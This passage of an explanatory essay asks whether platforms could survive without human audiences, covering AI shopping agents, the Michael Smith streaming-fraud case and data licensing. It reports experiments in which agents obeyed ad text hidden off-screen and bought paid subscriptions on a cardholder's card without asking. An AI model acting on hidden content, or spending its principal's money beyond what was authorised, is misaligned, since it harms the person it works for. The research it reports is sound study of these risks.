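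This would ruin a cultural platform rather than free it from needing an audience. Robots in a mine don't listen to music, so a music service would fade. Unlike a government that discovers oil, which gets richer as it stops needing its people's taxes, a platform whose audience had no money would get poorer. It might survive as a small service for the owners of the mines.

People could keep some spending power if they owned part of the automated economy. If Norway paid out 3 per cent of its oil fund a year, each inhabitant would get about $9,000, plenty for subscriptions but not enough to live on there. Few other countries own anything comparable for their people. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own roughly nine-tenths of all shares, so if income shifted from wages to capital, spending would probably become even more unequal.

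A government could also tax AI companies and give the money to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would restore people's influence over the state, but it could preserve their influence over platforms. A subscriber who pays with money from the state brings in as much revenue as one who pays from wages, and can cancel just as easily.

Drago and Laine doubt that governments would pay for this, because a country that taxed its AI companies heavily could fall behind its rivals. That argument is stronger against a tax on profits, which a company can move abroad, than against a tax on data centres, which are hard to move.

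### How agents respond to advertisements

AI agents that shop for people are already on the market. Amazon's *Buy for Me* service completes purchases from outside sellers at a customer's request, according to *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026). The paper also cites an estimate that visits to American retail websites from generative AI tools rose by 693 per cent between the 2024 and 2025 holiday seasons, from a modest base. When an agent reads a web page for someone, that person may never see the advertisements on it.

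AI agents don't simply ignore ads. In *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) built a mock hotel-booking site with a banner ad and sponsored listings. They gave agents ten tasks, such as booking a romantic holiday, and ran each task ten times with each AI model.

| Model | Bookings completed in 100 runs | Made through an advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 84 | 65 |
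| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 70 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 43 | 32 |

About three-quarters of each model's bookings came through an advertisement, a high rate by human standards. But the banner advertised a romantic hotel in Paris, which suited most of the tasks. When the task asked for something cheap, the agents chose the same €139-a-night hotel at least nine times out of ten. They seem to have treated the advertisement as information about a hotel and used it when it matched the request.

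In a second experiment, described in *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) sent agents to a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website. The agents never clicked banners that were only pictures, even when the picture included the words "Order Now". When the researchers laid a real button over the banners, the three models clicked them in five to seven of ten runs. When they placed text outside the visible page, where software could read it but people couldn't see it, the models clicked in nine or ten of ten runs. Advertisers could therefore address an agent without its owner knowing, even if she was looking at the same page.

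The same agents resisted some of the tricks that work on people. One trick was a tracking-consent pop-up with urgent warnings and a claim that 97.3 per cent of users had agreed. None of the models accepted tracking in 30 runs.

A platform's own recommendations influenced AI shopping agents far more than an advertiser's label did. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents eight products at a time in a mock online shop and randomly varied their prices, positions and labels. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time, a "Sponsored" label lowered the chance to between 7.9 and 8.9 per cent, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised it to between 19.9 and 42.6 per cent. With one model, moving a product from the bottom corner to the middle of the top row increased its chance of being chosen about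 fivefold.

A platform visited by agents could therefore still sell good positions and its endorsement. Sellers would also write product descriptions for agents. When Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite a product's description, sales rose clearly in a quarter of the trials, once by more than 23 percentage points.

The agents' choices could also be very narrow. They never picked some stapler brands, and one model chose a particular fitness watch 45 per cent of the time, while the others chose it only about 25 per cent of the time. If agents chose songs that way, the most popular AI model could affect a musician's income more than any radio station. However, Allouah and colleagues told the agents to buy for a typical person, and agents that knew their owners' tastes would probably make more varied choices.

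All three experiments used models that are now out of date. One update during the research switched a model's preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. The exact percentages are a poor guide to what agents do today, but the experiments show that software can act on an advertisement and complete a purchase.

### Whose money agents spend

In the newspaper experiment, one task was to look for a prize draw and enter it. The only draw on the site required a paid subscription, and the researchers had given the agents an invented person's card details. Two of the models bought the subscription in all ten runs, and the third bought it in seven. But when a subscription would only have made a task easier, the agents found a way to avoid paying. They seem to have treated the instruction to enter the draw as permission to spend whatever the subscription cost.

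They also differed in how much they spent. When free to choose among three digital plans, Claude picked the cheapest in 24 of 30 subscriptions, while Gemini picked the most expensive in 20 of 27. A newspaper would much prefer agents that choose the most expensive plan, but the cardholder would have to pay for it.

Agents can multiply views without adding any money. Suppose 1,000 people each spend 50 a month online, and their agents view ten times as many pages as the people used to. Ads get ten times as many views, but advertisers are still competing for only 50,000 a month in spending. Once advertisers notice, they will pay about a tenth as much per view.

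Proposals for a web built around agents usually still assume that the agents serve people. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) describes an "agent attention economy" in which services compete to be chosen by agents, but the human user is still the ultimate beneficiary. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent should owe a website whatever the person it represents would owe. A newspaper subscriber could send her agent to read the newspaper for her, and the newspaper would still need her subscription.

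However, an agent that renewed ten subscriptions every month could make a customer as unaware of paying as a hidden tax does. Guo and colleagues assume in their model that the agent chooses a product and the customer approves the purchase. She can refuse at that point, but the approval step protects her only if she reads what she is approving.

Even an honest assistant can lead people to a worse choice. In the same model, an assistant ranks the products correctly, shows each customer the two that are best for her, and lets her decide. A customer who used to choose between an excellent product and a basic one may now see the excellent one beside a fairly good one. The smaller difference in quality makes the difference in price stand out more, so she may switch to the fairly good one and lose more in quality than she saves.

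Agents can also reduce platforms' income. The shopping platform in the model earns a commission on the products it hosts but nothing on those an agent finds elsewhere. Even the AI design that is most profitable for the platform can earn it less than having no AI.

Advertisers can follow people to the assistant. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose an e-book. People picked sponsored books far more often when a conversational assistant promoted them than when the books appeared prominently in search results. The company running the assistant could take advertising money that used to go to websites or video services, but like them, it would need a human audience.

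Most platforms are trying to keep agents out. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's head of product threatened to ban anyone who experimented with this kind of automated access. Amazon, WhatsApp and *The New York Times* restrict it in their terms of service. Platforms object partly because agents add load to their servers and copy their data. But they would probably welcome agents if a machine viewer were worth as much to them as a human one.

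Pattison and colleagues want the law to let people send agents wherever they are entitled to go themselves. They argue that agents could find complaints that many users share and help those users leave together. Disney's subscribers had to hear about the campaign, find the right page and cancel one by one, whereas a million agents could do it in an afternoon. Agents loyal to their owners could therefore give audiences more influence over platforms, and a ban on agents would also prevent that.

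Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, has come closest so far to having an audience made up only of machines. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while people watched. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents. Somebody had to set up each agent and pay for its AI model before it could post, so the agents cost their owners money rather than earning income for the site. Meta, which makes nearly all its money from showing advertisements to people, bought Moltbook in March.

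### Michael Smith's listeners

On 6 October 2026 a federal judge in New York sentenced Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, to 18 months in prison for faking an audience. According to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026), Smith created thousands of fake accounts on streaming services between 2017 and 2024, then used bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collected the royalties. He has to pay back almost $8.1 million.

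Smith's operation had more than a thousand bot accounts at its height, according to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), while NDTV's *10,000 Bot Accounts, AI Songs* reports as many as 10,000 at once. In April 2023 the bots played his music about 81 million times through family plans on YouTube Music, compared with 9.3 million plays for all of Taylor Swift's music. To match the bots, more than 5,600 people would have had to listen to three-minute songs day and night all month.

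Streaming services look for sudden jumps in the plays of a single song, so Smith needed AI to make thousands of songs and spread the plays among them without any one standing out. "We need to get a TON of songs fast," he wrote to his collaborators. Fortune (2024) gives the indictment's figures of 661,000 plays a day and $1.2 million a year, which works out at half a cent per play.

He paid for the accounts, so his bots were nominally subscribers. He often used family plans, which Complete Music Update describes as the cheapest way to buy accounts in bulk. The bots made him money because many streaming services put a share of everyone's payments into a common pool and divide it by number of plays.

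Suppose a service has 1,000 human subscribers who pay 10 each, puts 70 per cent of its revenue into a pool for musicians, and keeps the rest. If the subscribers play songs 100,000 times, musicians receive 7,000, or 0.07 per play. A fraudster then buys ten accounts for 100 in total and has bots play his own songs another 100,000 times.

| | Before the bots | With the bots |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10,000 | 10,100 |
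| Royalty pool | 7,000 | 7,070 |
| Total plays | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Royalty per play | 0.07 | 0.03535 |
| Paid to musicians whom people play | 7,000 | 3,535 |
| Paid to the fraudster | 0 | 3,535 |
| Kept by the service | 3,000 | 3,030 |

The bots account for half of the listening, but people still provide 99 per cent of the money. If all the human subscribers left, the pool would shrink to 70, and the fraudster would lose 30 by continuing. His bots can't support the service, because they exist only to collect money that human listeners have paid in.

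The musicians lose almost half their income, while the service gains 30. In the short run, the service has little financial reason to look for the bots. It may still look for them, because record companies could take their music elsewhere, and advertisers on a free service would be paying for listeners who can't buy anything. Deezer says most plays of fully AI-generated tracks on its service are fraudulent, and it excludes the fraudulent plays from royalties.

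Services could also pay each subscriber's 7 only to the artists that subscriber had played. Ten bot accounts would then earn the fraudster 70 for the 100 he paid. The fraud depends on pooling subscribers' money as much as on AI, which just makes it easy to produce enough songs to hide the fraud.

### Money from AI companies

AI companies use software to collect what people have written on the web. Search engines did the same for years, but they sent websites visitors in return. Bandara and colleagues cite an estimate that by mid-2025 Anthropic's software was reading 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's internet traffic, began blocking such software unless a website allowed it, and gave websites a way to charge for each page.

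An AI company's payments to a website are the closest parallel to oil income in this comparison. The company may earn its money from law firms and banks that have nothing to do with the website's readers, so its payments could continue after many of those readers had left.

So far the payments are small. Of Reddit's $1.3 billion revenue in 2024, about $115 million, or 9 per cent, was "other revenue", which came mainly from licensing its users' posts. In the third quarter of 2025, other revenue was $36 million out of $585 million, or about 6 per cent. The share fell because advertising grew much faster, so Reddit became more dependent on its human audience over that period.

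A platform that earns income from data also needs people to contribute again. AI companies already have machines that can write, so they pay Reddit for posts by people with something to say about a broken dishwasher or a rare disease. In the model by Luo and colleagues, a platform can pay creators to keep supplying data even if it leaves them no customers. Reddit's users are unpaid, and someone who posts a question wants other people to read and answer it, and would soon stop posting if nobody did. Unless Reddit started paying its contributors, it would have to keep a human audience to have anything to license.

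A platform that did pay creators could manage with very few human readers. It would have human creators and a machine audience, the reverse of the creator-independent platform. It would probably look more like an employer than a place to spend the evening, and it would pay for whatever material its customers' AI systems lacked, which might be medical advice in Swahili rather than songs.

### A rich owner

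A platform can also survive on its owner's money. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022, and in July 2023 he said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half and the company was still spending more cash than it took in. A company without a rich owner might have had to win the advertisers back or close, but X carried on. Musk's AI company, xAI, took over X in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026. X now belongs to a business that also launches satellites and sells internet access, and the income from those services doesn't depend on people reading X.

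Suppose a platform's owner earns 1,000 a year from other businesses, and the platform takes in 100 and costs 90 to run. He changes the ranking to promote his own opinions, and a third of the audience leaves. Revenue falls to about 67, so the platform loses about 23 a year. On its own, it would eventually run out of money, but he can cover the loss with 2.3 per cent of his other income and keep the new ranking.

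The audience's money no longer restrains this owner much, but he still wants people to read his opinions. If everyone left, he would be paying 90 a year to reach no one. When viewers leave, he therefore loses influence rather than revenue. He also has less reason than an advertiser to prefer rich viewers, since a poor viewer's vote counts as much as a rich one's.

An owner might want something else from the platform, such as training data. xAI trains its AI system, Grok, on posts on X, and such an owner would care about losing contributors for the same reasons Reddit does. Shareholders can also lose patience with a platform that loses money. An owner who sells shares in the parent company has to justify the spending to them, unless he controls enough votes to ignore them.

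### Which threat has the most evidence behind it?

Income from outside the audience has the most evidence behind it, mainly because X lost around half of its advertising revenue and kept going. This is good evidence that an owner can make a platform much less dependent on the money its audience brings in, but it doesn't show that a platform can do without an audience. Data licensing also brings in significant income, though at Reddit it is still less than a tenth of revenue and depends on people writing the posts.

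The next threat is that audiences lose spending power. The *Daily Herald* had millions of loyal readers, but advertisers hardly wanted them because they were poor. The same could happen to people made poor by AI. AI has not yet caused a fall in wages on anything like the scale of the example, and if it did, governments could replace some of the lost income. This threat would also affect people unequally, because a platform could go on serving those with money while the rest of its audience lost their influence over it.

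There is much less evidence that agents could replace human audiences. Agents can already watch and buy, but in the experiments they paid with their owners' cards. They would become an independent source of income only if companies began using them to buy cultural work that no person would ever see or hear. Apart from purchases of training data, there is hardly any sign of that.

Fake listening is the best documented of all, since a court has convicted someone of it. It is also the least able to replace human audiences, because no fraud of this kind, including Smith's, can succeed unless people pay for music.
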